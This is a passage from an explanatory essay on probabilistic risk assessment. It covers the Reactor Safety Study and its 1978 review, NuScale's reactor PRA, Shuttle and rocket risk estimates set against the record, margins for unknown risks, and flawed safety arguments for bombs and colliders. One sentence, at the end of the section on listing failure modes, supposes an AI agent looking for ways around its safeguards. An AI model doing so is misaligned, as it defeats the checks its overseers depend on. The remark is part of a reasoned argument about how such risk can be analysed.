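In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try. Some officials were nervous about attempting such a study before anyone knew how to do it. Rasmussen's team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. They borrowed event trees and fault trees from the Defense Department and NASA and analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main type used in the United States. The NRC published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

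The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, give or take a factor of five. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, this meant one chance in 200 each year. American commercial reactors had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record supported an upper bound of 1.5% per reactor-year, 300 times the team's estimate, so the evidence for the lower figure came entirely from the trees and the numbers in them.

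The team also calculated what would happen after a melt, using 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They concluded that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that an accident killing 1,000 people or more would happen about once in 100 million reactor-years. According to the study's executive summary, a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite falling on an American city.

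The detailed analysis had more practical uses. It showed that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, and that a problem with one type of valve contributed most to the pressurised-water reactor's melt probability. Operators whose plants had that problem dealt with it. They could see that the valves deserved attention without knowing whether the true melt frequency was one in 20,000 or one in 5,000.

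### The review of 1978

After criticism from scientists and members of Congress, the NRC appointed seven specialists in 1977, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely, but they criticized the way Rasmussen's team had applied it. They couldn't determine whether the melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. They wrote that a factor of five was too small, and declined to offer a replacement in the time they had.

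Their worst example concerned common-cause failure. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, and Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all stick. The team had too little data to estimate this directly, so it used two extreme models. If the rods fail independently, each with probability 10^−4, all three fail with probability 10^−12. If one single-rod failure in a hundred affects all three, the probability is 10^−6. The team multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 10^−9. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10^−7, which is 500 times as high.

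Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure assumed that the problem the calculation was supposed to address did not exist, yet using it made the answer a thousand times smaller than the upper figure. They preferred to estimate from experience. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found one shutdown system that would not have worked, during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. That suggested a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the figure in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

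Other errors biased the estimate in both directions. Rasmussen's team did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which made the estimate too high. They treated fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible, but the reviewers were not convinced. They also applied results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one kind of melt by a factor of ten, and many of the 98 lacked it.

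Where the team lacked data, it had relied on engineers' opinions. The reviewers accepted this for familiar events and compared it to betting on horses, where the starting odds match the results well over many races. They were more cautious about opinions on events that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core.

Understating the uncertainty also makes the average risk look smaller. Rasmussen's team reported medians, and some readers mistook them for averages. The team used a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided, so its average is higher than its median. The average is about 1.6 times the median if the 90% range extends a factor of five above and below the median, and more than five times the median if it extends a factor of twenty. An analyst who gets the median right but makes the range too narrow can therefore understate the expected number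 of accidents several times over.

The nuclear industry's own reviewers agreed about the uncertainty but drew a more favourable conclusion about the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the safety study's average was probably too high by a factor of 12, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Interviewed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right, but that nobody could measure whether they were.

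In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement accepting the review's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not to state a system's absolute failure probability without adequate data. This was sensible, because an error that affects two designs equally largely cancels when an analyst compares them. Ten weeks later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak that operators misunderstood, a kind of sequence that Rasmussen's team had considered important.

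### A reactor with no operating history

Rasmussen's team could draw on 200 reactor-years of experience with the reactors they were studying, but the designers of a first-of-a-kind reactor have none. The American company NuScale has designed a small reactor module that sits in a pool of water and relies on natural circulation to cool its core. The NRC cleared the current version, the US460, in 2025, after its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards completed its own assessment, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025). According to Power Magazine, the review confirmed a core damage frequency significantly below that of the current US fleet.

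For the previous version, the NRC's published tables give a frequency of 4.1 × 10^−11 a year for accidents during normal operation that damage more than one module, or about once in 24 billion years. Showing this by experience would take more than 70 billion years without such an accident. The tables also give 8.8 × 10^−8 a year for accidents in which a crane drops a module, which is about 2,000 times higher. When designers remove most of the familiar ways to damage a core, an event that would hardly matter at an older plant can dominate the total.

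Multiplying the failure probabilities of parts can produce very low accident frequencies. Suppose an initiating event happens once a century and three safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, the accident frequency is 10^−11 a year. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a single cause disables all three, the frequency is about 10^−8 a year, a thousand times higher. Nobody can measure a shared failure probability that small for equipment that has never operated, so an estimate this low depends mostly on what the analysts assume about independence.

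*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, from the NRC staff's review of the US460, describes how NuScale found its inputs. NuScale's analysts grouped the possible disturbances into 11 initiating events. To estimate how often a pipe would break, they multiplied its length in the drawings by an industry failure rate. For ordinary components, they used average failure rates from existing American plants, which the NRC staff considered appropriate.

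Data from existing plants was less useful for the emergency cooling valves, which are unique to NuScale. The analysts built fault trees for the valves using general industry data and design information. The NRC staff had limited confidence in the results. The lowest-quality data affected the most important part of the calculation, since about 90% of the core damage sequences during normal operation involve these valves failing to open fully.

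Human error was also uncertain, because NuScale had not yet written its operating procedures or laid out its control room. When the analysts raised every human error probability to the top of its plausible range, the core damage frequency rose by a factor of 2.8 and the frequency of a large radioactive release by 6.4, but both remained within the NRC's goals. The analysts also never let the combined probability of several human errors fall below 1 in 100,000, even when the product of the separate probabilities was smaller. This floor is a crude but useful protection against assuming too much independence, since a crew that has misread one situation is more likely to misread the next.

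The NRC staff noted that NuScale's stated uncertainty covered the model's inputs but not its structure, so the real uncertainty could be larger. They focused on what the analysis showed about the design's strengths and weaknesses, as the 1979 policy had recommended. Lewis and colleagues had called peer review the best way to ensure that such work was credible, but NRC guidance does not require an outside peer review of a PRA at the design stage. NuScale assessed its own analysis against an industry standard, and the staff audited a sample of that assessment.

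PRA sometimes produces unfavorable results for a new design. Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a small reactor in Britain, reported that the core damage frequency of its early design exceeded the lower of its own targets by less than a factor of ten. Such a result gives engineers a reason to change the design while changes are still cheap.

### Cooling that can fail with nothing broken

Older reactors rely on pumps to cool the core in an emergency, and engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by counting past failures. A passive cooling system uses gravity, condensation and natural circulation. It has fewer parts that can break, but the flow of water might still be too weak to remove the heat, a failure that component statistics do not cover. For example, gas might collect where steam should condense, or the water level might start lower than expected.

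Analysts estimate the probability with a physical simulation. They give each uncertain condition a distribution, run the simulation with many combinations, and find how often the result crosses a damage limit. In simplified form,

P(cooling fails) = P(peak fuel temperature > limit, across the range of possible conditions)

NuScale's limit for emergency cooling was about 1,200 °C at the surface of the fuel rods, with part of the core uncovered for a sustained period. The uncertain conditions included the water level, the amount of gas and how easily water flows through the valves. The resulting probability goes into the event tree just as a pump's failure probability does.

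This replaces a question about failure records with one about the accuracy of a simulation. NuScale had tested its computer code against experiments, but the NRC staff pointed out that nobody had validated it specifically for deciding which PRA sequences damage the core, and they ran their own calculations as a check. NuScale had also done its full study of passive reliability on the earlier design and repeated only the most demanding cases for the US460. Multiplying the failure probabilities of both cooling systems by ten did not change the core damage frequency. This is good evidence that the total does not depend on those probabilities being exact, but much weaker evidence about a physical effect that the simulation leaves out.

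The review of the earlier design raised a problem of this kind. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the chain reaction. During a long passive cooldown, steam condenses on the steam generator tubes and runs back as water with very little boron in it. If the emergency valves then open, this water could flow into the core and restart the chain reaction, even though every component has worked as designed. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reported that the NRC's advisers judged the design safe to build in 2020, but still counted boron dilution and the performance of the emergency valves among several potentially risk-significant items that were incomplete.

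NuScale changed the design in response to hazards like this one. The US460 has extra flow paths that keep the water mixed, and its emergency cooling system adds boron when it operates. So careful reviewers can find a failure before anyone builds the reactor, even when no component record would suggest it. They found this one by studying the physics of the design, and a fault tree could not have included it until they did.

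### Licensing by frequency and consequence

Core damage frequency is a useful measure for reactors with solid fuel, where melting is the main route to a large release of radioactivity. It is a poor fit for some newer designs, such as those whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt, so regulators need a measure for these designs that does not depend on a particular kind of damage.

A frequency-consequence target is one such measure. It is a line on a graph that plots the frequency of each accident sequence against the radiation dose it would cause near the plant. The line permits lower frequencies for larger doses. In 2020 the NRC endorsed an industry method that applies such a target to reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The idea is much older. Rasmussen's team had plotted frequency against deaths, and estimated that accidents killing at least ten people would happen about once in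 3 million reactor-years and those killing at least 100 about once in 10 million. The two goals that the NRC applied to NuScale follow the same principle, with limits of 10^−4 a year for core damage and 10^−6 a year for a large release.

Analysts can sometimes meet a target for single sequences by redrawing the event tree, without making the plant any safer. If a sequence exceeds the target, they can divide it into ten narrower sequences, each a tenth as frequent, and all ten may fall below the target. A regulator therefore also needs a limit on the total across all sequences.

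American reactor licensing rules now give risk calculations a larger role. The older rules suit large water-cooled reactors, and in 2019 Congress directed the NRC to write new ones for any type of reactor, as Orrick's briefing *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. The new rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, and developers can choose whether to use them, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The NRC says they allow more flexibility in design and operation based on risk analyses.

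This gives PRA more influence over the designs with the fewest records to support it. Nuclear Engineering International reported a related concern from the review of NuScale's method for sizing its emergency planning zone, the area around a plant that must be ready for an accident. Reviewers approved the method with conditions, but noted that a small zone would be harder to justify for reactors that do not use ordinary water, because those reactors have little operating experience and may lack sound estimates of how often severe accidents happen.

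### Listing the ways to fail

Even with good data, PRA depends on analysts being able to list the important ways of failing in advance. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list was complete, but they had a good argument that it nearly was. They knew where all the significant radioactive material in a plant was, a large release required the fuel to melt, and physics allowed only a few ways of melting it. They could work backwards from the melted core, so even an unforeseen chain of events would have to end in too much heat or too little cooling.

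Lewis and colleagues agreed that a mathematically complete list was impossible. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to an outcome, and many components can partly fail, as when a valve leaks, which is hard to represent in a tree with two branches at each point. They proposed that analysts should instead be able to show that whatever they left out adds little to the total risk. In the three years since the study, nobody had identified a new sequence large enough to double the estimated risk. Some reviewers took this as a sign that missing sequences would multiply the total by a small factor at most.

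One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown sequences in such a complex machine and be highly confident that the total was far below the limit set by experience. His objection is strongest where the calculated frequency is lowest, because an omitted sequence of one in a million per year would raise an estimate of one in 20,000 by only 2% but would raise an estimate of one in a billion about a thousandfold. The backwards argument from physics also depends on a known end point and on safeguards that fail only by accident, and neither condition would hold for an AI agent that could look for ways around its safeguards.

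## How wrong early estimates were and how to allow for it

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003, or about one crew in every 68 flights. Consultants, engineers and managers had estimated the risk before either accident, so we can compare their estimates directly with what happened, which is possible for few other rare disasters.

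### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew differed by a factor of a thousand. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

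The chance of losing two or more crews in 135 flights was about 39% if the engineers were right, and less than one in a million if the managers were.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a study that NASA funded, collected several other estimates:

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew per flight |
|---|---|
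| Consultants' engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Consultants' analysis with more use of data, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first PRA, limited in scope, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs after the Columbia accident, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses over the whole programme | 1 in 68 |

The 1983 estimate, made before anyone had built a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the Shuttle, came within a factor of two of the final record. The 1995 PRA covered the engines, the boosters and only three of the orbiter's own systems, and omitting the other systems could only lower the total risk it calculated.

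The early flights were also more dangerous than the average over 135 flights suggests. Teri Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which included everything the agency had learned in thirty years, to calculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011) quotes a newspaper report of NASA's retrospective study that gives a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. Benjamin and colleagues use a slightly lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight.

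These hindsight figures are still calculations, made by people who knew which failures to look for. If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a crew. Either NASA was lucky or the hindsight figures are somewhat too high.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after accidents, when those causes became obvious. Benjamin and colleagues put the drop after the Challenger redesign at about 40% and the drop after Columbia at about 35%. In between, the risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the fuel tank and more foam began to break off in flight.

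Before the accidents, NASA engineers knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, which destroyed Challenger, and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter, which destroyed Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call these risks "underappreciated" rather than unknown. They blame overconfidence after earlier successes and poor validation, such as a model of foam damage that nobody had properly tested across the full range of flight conditions. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have predicted with the knowledge of the time. Listing more accident sequences would not have corrected this kind of error, because the sequences could already have been on the list with probabilities that were far too low.

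### First flights of new rockets

New rockets fail much more often than established ones. Benjamin and colleagues compiled launch records for 19 rocket systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. Five of the 19 (26%) failed on their first launch. Among the systems that flew at least five times, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all 3,665 launches.

The NASA manager John Honeycutt gave a higher failure rate for first flights, telling reporters that new rockets have historically succeeded on their debut about half the time (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). The figures need not conflict, because the rate depends on what counts as a new rocket or a failure. Benjamin and colleagues leave out partial failures and treat successive versions of a rocket as one system with one first flight.

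Early failure rates also depend on how much of a rocket's design is new. The American Atlas failed ten times in its first 19 flights. Delta's designers started from the existing Thor missile, which had failed in five of its ten first-year launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta's early failure rate was less than twice its long-run rate, while Atlas's was about five times its long-run rate. An assessor who used a single early failure rate for all new rockets would have been too pessimistic about Delta and too optimistic about Atlas.

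For the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues examined most closely, the chance of failure halved after about 40 flights. They attribute this to the policy of fixing each fault as soon as it caused a failure. A smooth decline in risk fits a rocket that fails often early on, since engineers can learn from many failures. It fits the Shuttle less well, since its risk stayed level for long stretches between accidents in Hamlin's analysis. A system that has not yet had an accident may still be about as dangerous as it was on its first flight.

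### Reactor accidents, predicted and observed

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors around the world had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and three accidents had melted a core, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%. The observed rate is still within the study's own range, which extended a factor of five on either side of its estimate, but it is close to the high end.

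With so few accidents, the result depends heavily on how analysts count them:

| Method of counting | Accidents or melts | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Fukushima as three melts | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 |
| Only the years up to Chernobyl | 2 | about 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only accidents from recognised risks | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

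Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once, because a single initiating event caused all the damage. This makes sense for estimating how often nuclear disasters happen. But the core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, and a reactor owner comparing it with a limit would count each melted core. Even when counted separately, the three melts are not independent evidence, since one tsunami caused them all.

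The count up to Chernobyl gives the highest rate, partly because the period ends just after an accident. Benjamin and colleagues use it to argue that early reactors were riskier than later ones, and conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's estimate. That conclusion also relies on Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor very different in design from the two American reactors Rasmussen's team studied. Without Chernobyl, there were two accidents, or roughly one in 7,500 reactor-years.

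The lowest rate comes from counting only the accidents the study could have predicted. Benjamin and colleagues point out that Rasmussen's team had left out the poor control-room instruments that turned a small leak into a core melt at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. That leaves only Fukushima, which gives a rate close to the prediction. This method is generous to the forecasters because it excludes the accidents they missed. It does suggest that the study's error lay in the sequences it did not model, which caused two of the three accidents, and that its figures for the sequences it modelled may have been about right. Even this is uncertain. As Benjamin and colleagues note, some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too, and one accident can't show whether its predicted frequency was too low or the operators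 were unlucky.

### A margin for what the calculation leaves out

Managers of large projects usually add reserves to their forecasts of cost, weight and schedule, with good reason. The Apollo programme cost about three times its first estimate, and the James Webb Space Telescope had reached 3.6 times its original figure by 2013. Benjamin and colleagues observe that space and nuclear authorities had not required a similar reserve for accident probabilities. The authorities compared the calculated probability directly with the limit, in effect assuming that the risks outside the calculation were negligible.

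Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks. They express it as a ratio to the calculated risk:

initial risk = calculated risk × (1 + margin ratio)

If a PRA puts a new spacecraft's chance of losing its crew at 1 in 500 and the margin ratio is 4, the total risk with the margin included is 1 in 100. A project whose limit is 1 in 100 therefore needs a calculated risk of 1 in 500 or lower.

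The ratio depends on the design and on how the organisation works:

| Conditions | Margin ratio | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | Established rockets |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | about 1 | Delta |
| New technology and time pressure, partly offset by better priorities or management | about 2 | Atlas |
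| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | about 4 | Space Shuttle |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety far behind schedule | up to 9 | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

They consider a ratio of 4 between unpredicted and predicted risk typical for a complex system with little or no operating experience. Besides the rocket records, they cite military equipment that failed up to six times as often when new as when mature, and a method for estimating human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely. The reactor record also fits, since a total risk of four to ten times the predicted risk puts the ratio between 3 and 9.

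They multiply the known risk instead of adding a fixed amount to it because efforts to reduce known risks often reduce unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, crews began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids. This reasoning fails when engineers fix only the fault that caused the last accident.

The evidence behind the exact values is thin. The five rows mostly describe the histories of four rocket programmes, and the descriptions combine technology, time pressure, priorities and management style. Four cases are too few to work out how much each of these contributes. Most of the programmes had no PRA when they started, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer from the failure records how much of the early risk was known. The margin is also meant for competent calculations, and Benjamin and colleagues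 warn against applying it to analyses that knowingly leave out important risks. For example, even the largest ratio would raise the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 10,000.

In its 2014 report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that reports to NASA and Congress, warned that the actual risk of the Space Launch System, then a new rocket, and the Orion crew capsule "could be significantly higher than the calculated or 'advertised' risk", especially in early operations. The panel wanted a healthy margin between the calculated figure and the minimum acceptable level of safety.

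### The risk of flying Artemis

SLS and Orion carry astronauts for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, NASA put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125, the television station KRDO reported. A margin ratio of 4 raises that to 1 in 25.

Artemis I flew around the Moon and returned, but its heat shield did not perform as engineers had expected. NASA decided to change the next capsule's flight path rather than its heat shield. According to KQ2, Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent team that reviewed the problem, called the shield "deviant" but believed NASA understood it well enough.

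NASA published no risk figure for Artemis II, the programme's first flight with a crew. Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, told reporters that a spaceflight programme with regular launches might expect about one failure in 50 on its second or third flight. Artemis had gone more than three years without a launch, so he put the mission's risk somewhere between 1 in 50 and the 1 in 2 chance of failure on a first flight. He said NASA had calculated probabilities of losing the crew, but "I'm not sure we understand what they mean". In the agency's models, micrometeoroids and orbital debris are the largest single danger, but Honeycutt pointed out that the last two disasters had begun during launch.

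The highest risk NASA will accept for its upcoming Moon landings is a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations and 1 in 30 over the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). These figures are limits, although some news reports describe them as estimates. NASA's inspector general put the risk for Apollo crews at 1 in 10. All nine Apollo crews that flew to the Moon came back, which had about a 39% chance of happening at those odds.

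Artemis II flew in April 2026 (Howell, 2026, *What comes after the moon?*) and took four astronauts around the Moon and back safely. NASA (2026) confirmed after further analysis that the heat shield had performed as expected. But fifteen minutes before a crucial engine burn, the crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*).

Artemis II was the only crewed Artemis flight by December 2026, and its safe return is weak evidence for one published risk estimate over another. A safe return was 97% likely if the risk was 1 in 30 and 99% likely if it was 1 in 125. The next mission will test the landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and NASA hopes to land astronauts in 2028.

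### When the safety argument may be wrong

Multiplying a calculated risk by a safety margin does little when the risk is extremely small. A margin of 4, for example, turns one in a billion into one in 250 million. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) propose adding an allowance to the risk in such cases instead of multiplying the risk.

Their starting point is that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

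P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it gives a probability of one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it did. The total is

(10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−6

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer. Even a report that calls the catastrophe impossible leaves a risk of one in a million on these assumptions.

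The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the report had given a probability of 10%, the same allowance for flaws would have left it at almost exactly 10%.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats its interior. The theory can be adequate and the model built from it too narrow. Or the calculation can contain a slip, such as the mix-up between metric and imperial units that cost NASA its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Writing T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, they get

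P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If each of these has a 99.9% chance of being right, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

Without direct data on how often risk assessments are wrong, we can look at error rates elsewhere. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1% to 2% of the time. Another study found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. On this evidence, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a risk assessment is flawed looks optimistic.

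These rates should be used with care, because most errors would not turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. An analyst who counts every rounding slip as a flaw should use a much lower value for P(X|not A) than one who counts only mistakes that undermine the conclusion. Combining a high flaw rate from studies of minor errors with a high chance of disaster that fits only fundamental errors would exaggerate the risk.

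### Igniting the atmosphere

Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the reactions released enough energy to heat the next layer of air, the burning could spread around the world. The physicists checked this by comparing the energy the reactions would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose, mainly as radiation.

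Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that the air would always lose more energy than the reactions released, whatever the temperature, and that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could heat the air enough for ignition to be a concern. Where they lacked measurements, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, they chose values that exaggerated the danger.

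In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003) finds this reasoning convincing but points out that it doesn't yield a probability. That makes Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million hard to explain. Compton reportedly said in a published interview that the calculated chance was slightly below that limit. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the number through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

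In the formula, P(X|A) was effectively zero, so any remaining risk came from a possible flaw in the argument. The scientists mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. With Ord and colleagues' values of 1 in 1,000 for both terms, the risk is one in a million, a third of Compton's limit. If the chance of a flaw was instead 1 in 100, the risk is ten in a million and exceeds the limit. The decision would then have depended on how far to trust the argument, which could not be determined from the calculation.

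A later test showed that weapons physicists could make serious modelling errors. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The 1946 scientists' cautious assumptions gave some protection against wrong values for the processes they had included. But such assumptions can't protect against a process that the model leaves out, so Ord and colleagues think conservative estimates are not enough.

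### Colliders and the end of the Earth

Physicists faced similar fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began operating in 2000. One was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the planet. The reviewers had theoretical reasons to reject this. They also had observational evidence, since cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

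A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 × 10^−8. Brookhaven's reviewers used the survival of the Moon, and their revised upper bounds ranged from 2 × 10^−11 to 10^−5, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

These figures are upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero, but Kent's main objection is that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether a risk that high would be acceptable. With the six billion people then alive, the CERN bound allows 120 expected deaths and Brookhaven's most cautious bound allows 60,000. The CERN group also wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at the bound of 2 × 10^−9 a year, the expected number of catastrophes in that time is one. Brookhaven's reviewers had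 described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism they withdrew such statements and relied on the theoretical arguments instead, but Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version of their review.

Ord and colleagues also criticise the CERN argument for needing about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than 100,000 times the risk it was meant to rule out. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument had ignored the survival bias that Ćirković and colleagues later called anthropic shadow. Their corrected calculation put the risk below 10^−12 a year, so the conclusion still held, although the correction relies on a complex model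 of how planets form and on reasoning that some philosophers reject.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised the possibility of microscopic black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that these would not endanger the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created charged ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

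Ord and colleagues consider this a much better structure than a single long argument, because each part still offers protection if the one before it fails. But they concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the combined argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 × 10^−7. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and nobody had made a case for such a figure.

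Physicists have sometimes quoted far lower probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. That could fairly describe P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, but nobody can be confident enough in an argument for the figure to describe P(X), the overall probability. The LHC has now run for years without harm, but that doesn't test a probability that small.

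### The unknown term

Nobody knows the value of P(X|not A) in the formula, and Ord and colleagues agree that we have very little idea what it should be. A critic could object that they have replaced a calculated figure with the product of two guesses, and that their estimate of one in a million is meaningless.

Their reply is that the formula is useful even without a value for P(X|not A). Because probabilities cannot be negative,

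P(X) ≥ P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Anyone who claims that the risk is below some limit is also claiming that this product is below it, and should be able to give a reason. This is a good answer to someone who quotes a risk of 10^−40, but it does not establish that the risk is as high as one in a million, because a lower bound that contains an unknown is also unknown. The formula can therefore show that a safety report is insufficient without showing that the experiment is dangerous.

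The same reasoning limits how much safety anyone can demonstrate. Kent draws a comparison with British policy on radiation from nuclear waste and argues that the risk of killing everyone should be far below 10^−15 a year. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the probability that all three are flawed is 10^−9. To meet Kent's standard, a physicist would still have to show that the catastrophe had less than a one-in-a-million chance even if all three were flawed.

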